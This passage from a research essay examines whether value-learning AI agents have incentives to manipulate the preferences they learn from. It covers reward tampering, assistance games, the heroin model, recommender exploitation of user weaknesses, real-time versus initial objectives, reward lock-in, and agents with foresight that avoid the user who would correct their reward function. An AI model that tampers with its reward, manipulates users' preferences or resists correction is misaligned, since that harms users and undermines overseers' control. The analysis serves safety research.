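Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. For every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one, defined over a large enough set of possible environments, with the same expected reward functions and therefore the same optimal behaviour. But the uninfluenceable process may need odd reward functions. For the child facing four equally likely combinations, the correct reward function when both parents favour banking is (3/2)R_B − (1/2)R_D, which counts success as a doctor against the child, although neither parent advised that. The theorem also doesn't stop the chess agent from throwing its games, because it leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged and only supplies hypothetical facts under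 which throwing them would be correct.

### Taking the answer out of the agent's hands

The obvious fix is to base the reward on facts the agent can't affect. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with an envelope. An agent told to maximize the reward function that someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago has an uninfluenceable learning process. If the instruction instead refers to what the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write the contents. The process is uninfluenceable again if the instruction refers to what the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the agent on. The agent can still add its own note, but that note is no evidence of what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

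This counterfactual method can convert any learning process. The designers first choose a default policy π. For each possible environment, the agent works out which histories π would have produced, applies the original learning process to them, and averages the results:

P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ_{h_n} P(h_n | π, μ) P(R | h_n, ρ).

The right-hand side contains the environment and the default policy but not the agent's actual actions. On the grid, the default policy walks straight to the mother, which is why the second agent could act on her answer without having to ask for it. For Alice, the default might be an assistant that stays silent. The real assistant would then estimate what she would have asked for without its influence and act on that, so it would gain nothing from changing what she approves of by soothing her. This can also be read as a path-specific objective, which counts only effects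 along chosen causal paths.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues analyse this method and an alternative called direct learning in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In their test case, an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the program that computes the reward mistakenly favours rocks. Visiting the user's square corrects the program, while two other squares switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. An ordinary agent sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything. A counterfactual agent whose default policy is to go to the user and stay there can predict that the program would have rewarded diamonds under that policy, so it collects diamonds.

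In principle, a direct learning agent has no adjustable reward program. It treats the user's intended reward function as a hidden quantity, θ, uses whatever the user says or does as evidence about θ, and maximizes expected reward under its current beliefs. It visits a user it trusts as early as possible to learn what it should collect, and it ignores any source of information it distrusts.

In the causal diagram for direct learning, no path runs from the agent's actions to θ. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the agent's only possible reason to influence the user's data is to make them more informative about θ. They show something similar for the counterfactual method. For direct learning, the conclusion requires that the user's data don't directly affect the rest of the world, that θ doesn't affect how the world develops, and that rewards don't depend on the data. These assumptions are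 hard to satisfy with people. For example, data about preferences can change the person who supplied them, as happened with the participants who adopted opinions that experimenters had falsely recorded for them.

A direct learning agent might also interrogate the user by force to get better information. Another drawback is that it needs a likelihood function, a rule for how probable each piece of behaviour is given θ. The agent can't learn this rule from experience because it never observes θ, so the designer has to supply it. A common choice assumes that people are noisily rational, choosing better options more often but sometimes making mistakes. This assumption accounts for honest mistakes but not for data the agent has tampered with.

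The counterfactual method avoids the likelihood problem if the agent can learn how the user would have updated the reward function under the default policy. But it may ignore updates the user wouldn't have made under that policy. For example, if the assistant's accurate advice persuades Alice to take up running, the assistant keeps serving the preferences she would have had without the advice. Everitt and colleagues suggest letting users replace the learning process and having the agent evaluate its plans by the current process, so that it has no reason to resist the replacement.

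Armstrong and colleagues also concede that uninfluenceable learning requires a lot of work in advance. If the agent is told to ask a parent, someone has to define "asking" and "parent" precisely enough that the agent can't satisfy the instruction without actually asking a parent.

### Assistance games and the preference that can't move

The paperclip game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues is an example of direct learning. Researchers now usually call games of this kind assistance games. The human's preferences, θ, are fixed in these games, so the learning is uninfluenceable and the robot can't gain by shifting them. This safety comes entirely from the assumption that no action changes θ, and in the real world many actions do.

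A robot built on this model treats θ as fixed, so it expects a person to make the same requests whether or not it gives the sales talk that makes people fonder of paperclips. It therefore has no reason to give the talk in order to change those requests. But if it gives the talk for some other reason and the person then makes two paperclips, the robot can't tell that their preferences have shifted. It infers that they were keen on paperclips all along, and makes 90.

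If designers let θ change over time but leave everything else the same, the incentive returns. In the cooking game of Carroll and colleagues, a person starts out wanting to deliver plates, not onions, but can deliver three onions in the time it takes to deliver one plate. A robot that maximizes reward according to the person's preferences at each moment therefore has an incentive to make them prefer onions. It can do this by blocking the plates, because the person also cares about the score and will switch to delivering onions.

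Later work has only partly relaxed the assumption. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which Russell co-wrote, lets θ change from round to round but requires the whole sequence of preferences to be fixed before play. Under that restriction, it gives efficient algorithms for the human and the assistant. Over many rounds, the pair's average reward comes close to at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned on the same sequence. The paper also proves fundamental limits on learning to assist optimally when preferences can depend on earlier rounds. In that case, even the benchmark is doubtful, because a different assistant might have left the person with different preferences, and there would be no single sequence on which to compare the two.

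*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) likewise assumes a true goal that the human knows and the robot must infer, and gives an exact solution for games where one step is enough to resolve the robot's uncertainty. *The Specification Trap* (2025) criticizes the whole approach. It grants that assistance games handle uncertainty better than other methods and lead the agent to defer to human correction, but objects that the agent still optimizes against a fixed model of human preferences, however uncertain, and that a reward function inferred in one environment may no longer apply once the agent has changed that environment.

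### Heroin

Even with a fixed θ, an agent may behave in ways that look like deliberate manipulation. Armstrong argued this in a blog post, *Heroin model*, about an AI that treats human preferences as an unchangeable historical fact and still ends up creating an addict.

The AI can either force heroin on a person or not. The person then does one of five things, from strongly seeking heroin to strongly avoiding it. They will desperately seek more if the AI forces heroin on them, and will make moderate efforts to avoid it otherwise.

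The AI considers simple preferences, such as mildly disliking heroin, and conditional ones, such as strongly liking heroin if someone has forced it on you but mildly disliking it otherwise. There are five possible attitudes in each of these two circumstances, which gives 25 possible preferences. The AI initially assigns a probability of 0.45 to mild dislike in both circumstances and 0.45 to strong dislike in both. It is therefore more than 90% sure that forcing heroin on someone is bad, so it does not do so.

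Next, the AI learns exactly how people behave and assumes that they are rational. Only one of the 25 possibilities fits both the behaviour and the assumption, which is that the person strongly likes heroin if forced to take it and mildly dislikes it if not. In *Heroin model*, forcing heroin is worth 2 under this preference and refraining is worth 1. The AI therefore forces the heroin, and it correctly predicts that the person will want more.

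The AI's mistake is to assume that the person is rational. Heroin overrides whatever the person wanted before, so their craving afterwards is not evidence about their original preferences. The AI can't discover this by watching people, because any behaviour is consistent with rationality if the preferences are complicated enough. In this example, the AI behaved worse as its predictions improved. Its learning still counts as uninfluenceable under its own model, because the model assumes that the person always had a preference for heroin conditional on being given it. Uninfluenceable learning prevents an agent from choosing which reward function it learns, but doesn't guarantee that the agent interprets the evidence correctly.

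The most damaging objection in the discussion of *Heroin model* concerned the numbers 2 and 1. The person never gets to decide whether the AI forces heroin on them, so they would behave the same way if every outcome in the heroin case were worth 1,000 less to them. An AI that learned this version of their preferences would never force heroin on anyone, so the AI's choice depends on its prior, not on its observations. Armstrong agreed that utilities need a common scale before they can be compared. He said he had taken the strength of the craving as evidence of high reward. The critic asked why it wasn't equally good evidence that going without heroin had become miserable, and Armstrong conceded the point.

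The critic also proposed setting the scale by looking at whether people try to bring about the circumstance that triggers the conditional preference. Someone who tries to avoid being drugged shows that they consider the drugged life worse. If they don't care either way, the AI should value both cases equally, so it has no incentive to intervene.

They also disagreed about what to call the behaviour. Armstrong described it as making preferences easier to satisfy, since a craving for heroin replaces harder wishes about things like art and meaning. The critic replied that addicts might want twice as much heroin as the AI can supply, which would make their preferences harder to satisfy. The AI might still create the addiction, the critic argued, because addicts would seek the drug so strongly. On this view, the AI is producing people who chase rewards. An AI that only wanted preferences to be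 easy to satisfy would make people want something that is already true, such as that light travels faster than 100 metres per second.

The example is best read as proof that the incentive can arise under certain conditions. The AI has to learn to predict how people respond to heroin, explain that response as rational, and happen to put the two cases on a scale that favours heroin. A designer could make each of these modelling choices differently, but none of them involves telling the AI that it may change what people want.

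### Knowing people's values and knowing their weaknesses

The heroin AI would have done better if it had known that heroin distorts people's choices, which suggests that a value-learning agent should study human irrationality. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) argues that such knowledge also creates dangers.

They simulated a recommender that picks one video a day from 1,000 and tries to get the user to watch it to the end. Five numbers describe how well a video suits different tastes, such as genre and storyline, and five more describe tricks such as cliffhangers. Each user has five matching tastes and five matching weaknesses. If Δ_R is the distance between the video and the user's tastes, and Δ_p the distance between its tricks and the user's weaknesses, the user finishes the video with probability

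exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²).

Only tastes count toward the user's own reward, which is 10 − 100Δ_R² for watching and 0 for doing something else. The user is therefore worse off watching a merely adequate video than not watching it.

Averaged over 150 users, a recommender given both users' tastes and their weaknesses got them to finish about 77% of its videos and left them with a reward of about −2.4. A recommender that always picked the video the user would like best got them to finish only about 46%, but their reward was about +3. All the recommenders that maximized viewing made their users worse off. The one that started with only users' tastes did the least harm at first and became more harmful as it learned their weaknesses. The one that started with only their weaknesses did the most harm at first and then improved. Both moved toward the results of the recommender that started with both.

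Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is more dangerous for an AI to know people's irrationalities than their values. Their simulation supports this only for the early period, and the result follows fairly directly from its setup. Tastes and weaknesses are equally useful for predicting what users will watch, but only matching their tastes benefits them. In the long run, the AI's objective mattered more than what it knew at the start. The users' tastes also never change, so the simulation is about exploiting people as they are, not changing their preferences.

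Gorman and Armstrong advise that AI learn values directly, rather than first learning people's biases and then inferring their values from behaviour. This is hard to do if behaviour is the main evidence. They cite a proof that behaviour alone can't determine both a person's preferences and their irrationalities, so someone has to add assumptions about how the two combine. The heroin AI went wrong because it had a bad assumption of this kind. A better assumption would account for how heroin affects people's choices, which an agent would also need to know to exploit them.

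## Serving present, initial or future preferences

An AI that understood heroin perfectly would still need to know whether to go by a person's preferences before taking the drug or after. Designers face the same choice whenever a system can affect what people want. One popular answer is to serve the principal's current preferences and give no weight to those they may have later. The agent would then seem to have no reason to change anyone's preferences.

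That answer stops the agent from gaining when a principal whose preferences have changed approves of something they would have hated before. But the agent can still gain from what the changed principal does, and it may start to resist changes of mind that the principal would welcome.

### Three ways to add up a score

In reinforcement learning, the usual instruction is to maximize the sum of rewards over H steps. If preferences change along the way, the instruction is incomplete, because it doesn't specify which preferences to use for each step. Carroll and colleagues compare several ways of completing it, including these three:

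- The real-time objective scores each step by the preferences the principal holds at that step: U_RT = Σ_{t=0}^{H−1} R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).
- The final objective scores every step by the preferences the principal holds at the end: U_FR = Σ_{t=0}^{H−1} R_{θ_H}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).
- The initial objective scores every step by the preferences the principal held at the start: U_IR = Σ_{t=0}^{H−1} R_{θ_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).

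Only the subscript on θ differs.

Each objective has something in its favour. The real-time objective relies on the person living through a moment, who seems well placed to judge it. The final objective uses hindsight, which often improves people's judgement. The initial objective should give an agent no reason to tamper with later preferences, because they never enter the calculation.

Developers usually make this choice implicitly, through their training methods. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning receives its reward as people click, and each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment, so Carroll and colleagues class its objective as roughly real-time. They compare the standard way of training chatbots on human feedback to the final objective, because evaluators judge an answer after reading it, when any flattery has already had its effect. The initial objective resembles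 learning a reward function from a user and then training a system against it over long simulated conversations. All these matches are approximate and depend on simplifying assumptions.

Carroll and colleagues argue that the designer must still choose which preferences to serve even if θ is part of the state and a single reward function takes it as an input. The function must assign one number to each step, including steps that the person would score differently before and after their preferences change. Scoring each step by the preferences held at that moment is the real-time objective. Carroll and colleagues also prove that one can turn any of these objectives into an ordinary MDP by including the whole history in the state and giving the entire score at the end. Standard methods can therefore optimize any of the objectives in principle, but they don't help the designer choose one.

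### Bob, scored three ways

An assistant can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist with one step of conspiracy theories, and one step without them restores his original preferences. Before he is converted, Bob values a step of conspiracy theories at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once converted, he values them at 100 and −100 respectively.

The three objectives assign the same value to leaving Bob alone throughout, because his preferences then never change, but they assign different values to showing him conspiracy theories at every step.

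| Steps | Leave Bob alone (any objective) | Conspiracy theories, real-time | Conspiracy theories, final | Conspiracy theories, initial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | 100 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 200 | −200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 300 | −300 |

Under the real-time objective, converting Bob is a disadvantage at first and brings a benefit only from the third step. An agent that plans three or more steps ahead will therefore convert him and keep him converted.

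Under the final objective, a single step is enough to make converting Bob worthwhile. The agent shows him a conspiracy theory, he becomes a believer, and as a believer he gives that step 100 points. Leaving him alone would have earned 10. The agent loses no points at the start because Bob's original objection to being converted doesn't count.

The initial objective gives the answer most people would want, which is to leave him alone.

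A defender of the real-time objective could call the example unfair. If the numbers are right, three steps of conspiracy theories give Bob more total satisfaction than three steps without them, and perhaps we object only because we dislike conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues reply that this defence assumes both that the value of a stretch of someone's life is the sum of the values of its moments and that 100 points for the converted Bob are worth as much as 100 points for the original Bob. Philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions. Carroll and colleagues accept the first for their analysis, since all the objectives they compare are built on sums, but they take no position on whether the two Bobs' points are comparable.

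The defender could also suggest that if Bob hated the idea of conversion, he should have scored it below −100, and lower still if the agent was planning over a longer period. But the converted Bob could then raise his own scores for the same reason, and the two could keep adjusting their scores indefinitely.

This reply shows that the totals alone can't justify the real-time objective, but the totals may still be meaningful. Anyone who thinks the two Bobs' points are comparable, and trusts how they were measured, has to accept the conversion.

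### The argument for present preferences

The initial objective works well in Bob's case because of an idea that researchers first applied to self-modifying agents. Such an agent could rewrite its reward function to give the maximum reward for everything. Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to run into this problem, in 2007, when he was designing Gödel machines, which are programs that can rewrite any part of their own code, including the part that computes their reward.

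His solution, as Everitt and colleagues describe it, was to have the program evaluate each imagined future with the reward function it has while it is planning. They call this current-RF optimization, where RF stands for reward function. Let Θ_t be the reward function installed at time t, and let m be the last time step. At time k, an ordinary agent maximizes

Σ_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; Θ_t),

while a current-RF agent maximizes

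Σ_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; Θ_k).

The current-RF agent can predict a future in which it has rewritten its reward function, but it evaluates that future with the old function. If the old function rewards diamonds and the future contains none, the agent assigns no reward to that future.

Daniel Dewey made a related proposal in *Learning What to Value* (2011). In its simplest form, the agent applies a fixed utility function to the whole history of its actions and observations, rather than trying to maximize a reward signal. Dewey then extended the idea to an agent that is still learning its values. As the LessWrong discussion *Value learners and wireheading* explains, this agent has a probability distribution over utility functions and rules for updating it as the history unfolds. It picks the action with the highest expected utility across all possible future histories. It weights each future by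 how likely the action is to bring it about, and evaluates that future using the distribution it would have if that future occurred.

So Dewey's learner judges each future by what it would have learned there, rather than by what it believes now. Suppose an assistant of this kind treats Alice's approval as evidence of what she wanted all along. In a future where it has soothed her worries about her health, she approves of fast food, and the assistant evaluates that future with utility functions that favour fast food. Whether the assistant can gain by steering what it learns depends on whether its learning process is uninfluenceable, in the sense of Armstrong and colleagues.

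Abram Demski took up the difficulty in *Stable Pointers to Value*, a series of posts that began in 2017. He distinguished an easy problem from a hard one. In the easy problem, which Dewey's approach handles, designers can build the utility function into the agent and have it judge imagined futures directly. In the hard problem, the agent should value whatever satisfies a particular human, and the designers can only point at that human. Demski asked how an agent could want to satisfy a human without also wanting to make that human easy to satisfy.

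Applied to a principal, the argument for present preferences runs as follows:

1. The agent scores its plans by the preferences the principal has when the agent makes the plan.
2. Those preferences are already in the past when the agent acts, so changing the principal can't change the score that any outcome receives.
3. Therefore, the agent gains nothing by changing the principal.

Designers can make the first premise true by choosing a suitable objective, if they can find out what the principal currently wants. The second premise is nearly a truism. But the conclusion does not follow from them, because a fixed score closes only the evaluation path. Changing the principal can still change which outcomes occur through the behaviour path.

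### What a changed person does

Everitt and colleagues list the assumptions under which current-RF optimization works. One is that the reward function is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. This is often reasonable for a program inside a machine, but they mention that an agent might want to change its reward function where others can see it, to convince them that it will cooperate.

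For a person, the corresponding assumption would be that nothing they do depends on what they want. Everitt and colleagues were writing about the agent's own reward function, so this isn't an error in their work, but their guarantee doesn't apply to the principal's preferences.

Carroll and colleagues give an example of this, which they call implausible. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and would like to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. A day on which he drinks one unit scores −1 by his initial preferences. His assistant can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three units and drinks two.

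An assistant with the initial objective does that, whereas a real-time assistant would have left Charlie alone. Drinking two units scores 0 by Charlie's initial preferences, up from −1, but −5 by his new ones, because he is now worried about dehydration and still missing his target.

The assistant here changes Charlie's preferences on purpose. It gets him to drink more by changing his target, so it has an instrumental control incentive over his preferences, even though it never uses the new ones to score anything. Fixing the scoring standard also left him worse off than the real-time objective would have, the reverse of what happened with Bob.

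The example requires only a person who falls short of their goals and an assistant that can change those goals. A fitness app that sets someone's target at 12,000 steps so that they will walk 10,000 works in a similar way, and many people might be grateful for it. The example is a problem for the argument because it shows that an agent can have a reason to change the principal even when premises 1 and 2 are both true.

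*An investigation into when agents may be incentivized to manipulate our beliefs* extends the model of Everitt and colleagues, in which the reward function the designers intend stays fixed and only the one installed in the agent changes. In the extended model, the intended function can change too, because what a human wants from the agent depends partly on their beliefs, and the agent's actions affect those beliefs. Even opening or closing a door may change what someone believes about the room behind it. The new intended function then shapes the human's feedback, the feedback shapes the installed function, and the installed function determines the reward. An ordinary agent may therefore have an incentive to tamper with the human's beliefs.

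Scoring plans by the currently installed function breaks the last link of that chain but leaves open a separate route, in which the human acts on the altered belief and the action changes the state of the world.

### Preferences about one's own preferences

Everitt and colleagues also assume that rewards are state-based. When the agent uses a reward function to evaluate a future step, the result must depend only on the state of the world at that step, not on which reward function is installed by then.

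People often care about what they will want in the future. Alice may want to become someone who enjoys salad. A smoker may want to lose the craving for cigarettes, and the original Bob may dread becoming a conspiracy theorist, apart from any dislike of reading the material. If the agent scores plans by these present preferences, the score depends partly on what the principal later wants, so the agent can raise it by changing the principal's preferences or by preventing them from changing.

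Sometimes the principal wants their preferences changed, and an assistant for people who want to stop smoking would be useless if it couldn't help with that. The argument for serving present preferences doesn't distinguish this case from the others. It rests on the assumption that a score fixed in advance must be unaffected by how the person changes, which is false when the score includes the person's present preferences about their own future.

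Carroll and colleagues list as a limitation that their model's reward functions evaluate states and actions but can't directly evaluate a change from one reward function to another. The model can therefore represent a person's objection to being influenced only indirectly, through the scores the person gives to the actions that influence them.

### The poet who hates writing poetry

Charlie's assistant changed his preferences to change his behaviour, but an agent can also change someone's preferences just by giving them what they asked for. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Their principal, also called Derek, wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. Left to himself, he never pursues this ambition. His assistant could motivate him to pursue it, but once he was living as a poet, he would find that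 he couldn't stand it.

Under the initial objective, the best policy is to encourage Derek to become a poet and to keep encouraging him for as long as the interaction lasts. Every step of this life scores −10 under his new preferences. The size of the loss is arbitrary, and Carroll and colleagues point out that the example could be changed so that serving his initial preferences makes his later self as unhappy as one likes.

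The two definitions of incentive can classify this case differently. Suppose the assistant's encouragement is enough to keep Derek writing, whatever he comes to feel about it. His distaste then doesn't affect anything the assistant counts, so no causal path leads from the distaste to the assistant's utility. The assistant therefore has no instrumental control incentive, and the change in Derek is a side effect. Under the broader definition of Carroll and colleagues, the objective does give an incentive for influence, because every optimal policy leaves Derek with preferences he wouldn't have had if the assistant had done nothing.

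They also define an incentive to influence someone *toward* particular preferences. It exists if the person would most likely end up with those preferences under any optimal policy, but not under inaction. By this definition, the assistant has an incentive to move Derek toward hating poetry, even though it acted because of his love of poetry and gains nothing from the hatred.

A small change to the story can alter the first classification. If Derek's distaste might lead him to give up writing, it could lower the assistant's score, so the assistant has an instrumental control incentive to suppress it. The assistant has a similar incentive to change what Derek cares about if he can become a poet only after that change. The initial objective is the same in all these versions, so telling whether an induced change is a side effect or a means also requires knowing how Derek's wants affect what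 he does.

Assistants with the other objectives treat Derek differently. A real-time assistant leaves him alone, since his misery as a poet would count against it. An assistant with the final objective encourages him at every step except the last. Presumably, leaving him alone at the end lets his old ambition return, and he then gives high marks to all the poetry he hated writing.

Carroll and colleagues consider the outcome under the initial objective undesirable, but add that readers may disagree with their verdicts. Derek had said that he wanted to be a poet even if it made him unhappy, so a friend who helped him get started would hardly have wronged him. A friend who kept pushing after he wanted to stop would be harder to defend. The initial objective requires the agent to keep pushing, because it leaves out everything Derek has learned since.

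### Lock-in

The scores in Bob's table are for the case where he starts out with his original preferences. If he was already a conspiracy theorist when the assistant first asked what he wanted, the initial objective assigns 100 to every step with conspiracy theories and −100 to every step without them, so the best policy is to keep supplying them.

If Bob recovers by chance, the assistant should show him more conspiracy theories to convert him again, even though he now objects. Carroll and colleagues call this entrenchment of earlier preferences "reward lock-in". They adapted the term from "value lock-in", which writers on the long-term future use for the possibility of advanced AI fixing a whole society's values in place. Reward lock-in is a smaller and nearer problem, in which a system unnaturally keeps one person attached to one set of preferences while they use it. Carroll and colleagues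 accept that the two could overlap if people throughout society used such a system for long periods.

Their more realistic illustration is a therapy chatbot. Developers learn a reward function from what a user says he finds helpful when he signs up, at a time when he endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. They then train the chatbot to score well on that function over long conversations. The chatbot may encourage the unhealthy patterns, even if nobody asked for this and the user would otherwise soon have questioned them.

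An agent can also lock in someone's preferences by preventing an experience that would change them. The kitchen robot did this when it blocked an onion because its partner might have come to like delivering onions.

Carroll and colleagues warn that periodically asking people for new feedback and retraining the reward function on it may not be enough, because someone the system has kept in one state may sincerely ask to stay there. If the developers ask the converted Bob for feedback every month, he will keep requesting conspiracy theories.

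### Asking again at every step

A more flexible agent finds out its principal's preferences at every step and makes a new plan each time. At time t, it chooses the action that begins the plan with the highest value of

E[Σ_{τ=t}^{t+H−1} R_{θ_t}(s_τ, a_τ, s_{τ+1})].

At time t, the agent scores its whole plan by θ_t, the principal's preferences at that time. At t + 1, it discards the plan and makes another using θ_{t+1}. Most people who propose serving present preferences probably have this in mind. The personalized assistants criticized in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* also work roughly this way.

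Replanning removes some of the lock-in. The agent leaves the original Bob alone and gives the converted Bob his conspiracy theories, but if Bob recovers by chance, it no longer tries to convert him back. It encourages Derek while he is ambitious and leaves him alone once he hates writing. If his ambition returns, the agent will presumably encourage him again.

As that last case shows, replanning makes the agent inconsistent over time. On Monday it may plan to do something on Friday that it will refuse to do when Friday comes. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with the grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. An agent whose reward function initially favours rocks may spend several steps pushing them in. If the function is then corrected, the agent has to push the rocks out again to make room for diamonds.

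How such an agent responds to a coming change depends on whether it accounts for its own inconsistency when it plans. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two variants of current-RF optimization on this basis, and Carroll and colleagues note that the replanning rule above is essentially the variant that ignores the inconsistency.

An agent that foresees the update knows that its later self will pursue whatever reward function it has by then. By the present function, a later self with different aims is bad news. The foreseeing agent therefore has a reason to preserve the function it has now. In the causal diagram, the path runs

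A_1 → Θ_2 → A_2 → S_3 → R_3,

from the agent's first action through the next reward function to its own next action, and from there to a state that it scores by the first function. On the grid, the foreseeing agent stays away from the user, who would correct its reward function, and collects rocks. It also leaves alone the squares that would let it alter the function itself.

An agent that ignores the update chooses each action as if it will always serve its present reward function. It assumes that changing the function wouldn't affect its later actions, so it has no reason to prevent or cause a change. On the grid, it makes no effort to avoid the user, the user corrects its reward function, and it collects diamonds as intended. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong used the same approach in 2016 to design agents that don't resist being interrupted.

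So the agent with foresight protects the old preferences. This is a little uncomfortable, because designers normally want foresight. Everitt and colleagues connect the result to Stephen Omohundro's well-known 2008 argument that capable agents will generally try to keep their goals from changing. That argument depends on the agent considering the consequences of its own future inconsistency, so it doesn't apply to an agent designed to ignore them, however capable that agent is otherwise.

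### Which assistant Alice would want

Suppose Alice's assistant asks her every morning what she wants to eat and plans the rest of the week accordingly. On Monday she wants salads. An assistant with foresight can predict that if she gives up her diet by Friday, she will tell it so and it will order her a burger. That outcome is bad by her Monday preferences, so the assistant has a reason to keep her away from burger advertisements or to find an excuse not to ask her on Friday.

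The version that ignores updates plans salads for the whole week, and recommending them is all it does to keep Alice on her diet. On Friday it asks her what she wants, she says "burger", and it orders one.

Neither version is right for every principal. Everitt and colleagues write that the choice depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. Alice first asked the assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food, so she wanted protection from her later self. Someone whose politics changed after two years of reading would probably be outraged by the same protection.

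Ignoring updates also has practical drawbacks, because the assistant can't prepare for changes it could easily predict. It might sign Alice up for a year of salad deliveries on the first day of her diet, even if she has abandoned every previous diet within a fortnight. An agent that is uncertain about its future reward function and plans for several possibilities may be more careful about actions that are hard to undo. Everitt and colleagues count this caution as an advantage of the uninfluenceable learning methods over an agent that ignores updates. They add that such an agent optimizes an imaginary future, which may restrict how developers can train it.

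Developers may also get one of the variants without choosing it. Q-learning estimates the value of an action by assuming that the agent will act optimally afterwards. A related algorithm called SARSA uses the actions the agent later takes, so its estimates can reflect how interruptions and changed goals affect later behaviour. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some variants of SARSA may naturally foresee updates in the relevant sense, and that Q-learning may naturally ignore them.

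Foresight creates a separate incentive from the one in Charlie's case. Even if Alice never cooked or ordered a meal, what she wanted on Friday would matter to a foreseeing assistant, because her wishes would determine what the assistant did. Everitt and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the foreseeing agent's only possible instrumental goal for its reward function is to preserve it. The proof also assumes that changes to the function carry no information about how the world will develop. Otherwise, the agent might alter the function just to learn something from the user's reaction.

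The agent that ignores updates doesn't need that assumption, provided it also plans as if its later versions will not observe the changes. But it does need the reward function to be private and state-based, and neither is safe to assume with a human principal. An assistant that replans every day and ignores updates would still have a reason to frighten Charlie about dehydration, since the fright changes how much he drinks. Asking him again for his preference may make this worse. Once he aims for three units, the assistant serves that preference, and because he still drinks one unit less than he aims for, it now has a reason to make him aim for four.

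### What a defender can still say

The most modest defence of serving present preferences is that it removes the motive that originally worried people. An agent judged by its principal's changed preferences has a reason to seek out whichever changes make the principal easiest to please. A present-preference agent lacks that reason, and some researchers expect the changes it causes by accident to be milder. Derek's case shows that accidental changes can also be severe. Charlie's case is different because his assistant changed him deliberately. How often real assistants could gain by deliberately changing people is an empirical question that these small examples, with their invented numbers, can't answer.

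Another option is to keep the real-time objective and assume that the assistant can't influence its principal's preferences. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues do roughly this by requiring the whole sequence of preferences to be fixed before play. Bob's problem then never arises, but the assumption doesn't help if the assistant can affect what its principal will want.

A more ambitious defence against the charge of lock-in is that most people also want to be able to change their minds, and want their assistants to notice when they do. If Alice's present preferences include these wishes, an assistant that serves her present preferences will not hide the burger advertisements or skip Friday's question. On this view, lock-in is a sign that the designers measured her preferences too narrowly.

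This is a good reply, but it restores the original incentive. Suppose that on Monday Alice wants the assistant to give her, on Friday, whatever she wants on Friday. Scoring the week by Monday's preferences then means scoring Friday by Friday's preferences, so the assistant can again score higher by soothing her into wanting something easy to deliver. To prevent that, Monday's preferences would also have to include an objection to being soothed, and the assistant would have to know which influences she objects to. She might welcome an article about nutrition, resent a campaign of reassurance, and have no opinion about a cheerful remark on the fries.

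## How far ahead the agent plans

Alice's assistant can profit from what she will want on Friday only if Friday counts toward its score when it acts on Monday. One proposal is therefore to make the agent myopic, so that it gives no weight to anything beyond the current step. At each time t, it picks the action with the highest value of

E[R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})].

An agent that considers only immediate reward has no reason to cultivate preferences that would bring reward only later, or to keep Alice's preferences as they are for the sake of later rewards. It wouldn't, for example, hide burger advertisements to protect next week's diet plan. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) distinguish an agent with no motive to change people from one with a motive to keep them as they are. They often prefer the first, because people also change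 their minds in response to good arguments.

Researchers have disagreed about whether myopia works as a safeguard. Some recommended it, while others gave examples of one-step agents that still had an incentive to influence people. A 2019 talk on recommendations at YouTube suggested that a longer horizon can remove some incentives. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects of the horizon.

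### Three effects of a longer horizon

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If it takes twenty steps to teach someone a difficult idea, or to wear down their resistance to one, an agent that trains on ten-step episodes can't do either. The agent may also have to give up reward while it influences someone, and a longer horizon gives it time to make up the loss. But a longer horizon can also reveal long-term harm, if the harm eventually lowers the agent's score.

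A numerical example from Carroll and colleagues shows all three effects. An agent earns 1 point per step if it leaves a person alone. To change the person's preferences, it must first take two steps that each lose it 10 points. It then earns 9 points, 8, 7 and so on, until the reward becomes negative.

| Horizon | Total if the agent leaves the person alone | Total if it influences them |
|---|---|---|
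| 1 | 1 | Not yet possible |
| 2 | 2 | −20 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 15 | 15 | 19 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 |

Influence is the better choice only for horizons from 6 to 15. Cutting the horizon from 10 to 4 would therefore remove the incentive, but cutting it from 20 to 10 would create it. Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which influence is optimal exactly when the horizon is odd, though they don't expect anything like it in practice.

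### Why patience favours influence

For a simple class of problems, their Theorem 1 gives a condition under which a long enough horizon always creates an incentive for influence. The person starts in state s_0 with natural preferences θ_N and can acquire only one other set, the influenced preferences θ_I. This change is permanent and happens only if the agent takes a particular action in a state it can reach. There are finitely many states, and every action has a definite result.

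The theorem uses the real-time objective, U_RT, which scores each step by the preferences the person has at that step. Let r̄ be the long-run average reward per step:

r̄(π, s, θ) = lim_{h→∞} (1/h) U_RT(first h steps | π, s, θ).

Let s_I be the state just after the influence, and let Π_N be the set of policies that never influence the person. Suppose that for some policy π and some ε > 0,

r̄(π, s_I, θ_I) − max_{π_N ∈ Π_N} r̄(π_N, s_0, θ_N) > ε.

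If the influenced person can yield more reward per step in the long run than the uninfluenced person ever could, then for every sufficiently long horizon H, all policies that are optimal for U_RT influence the person's preferences.

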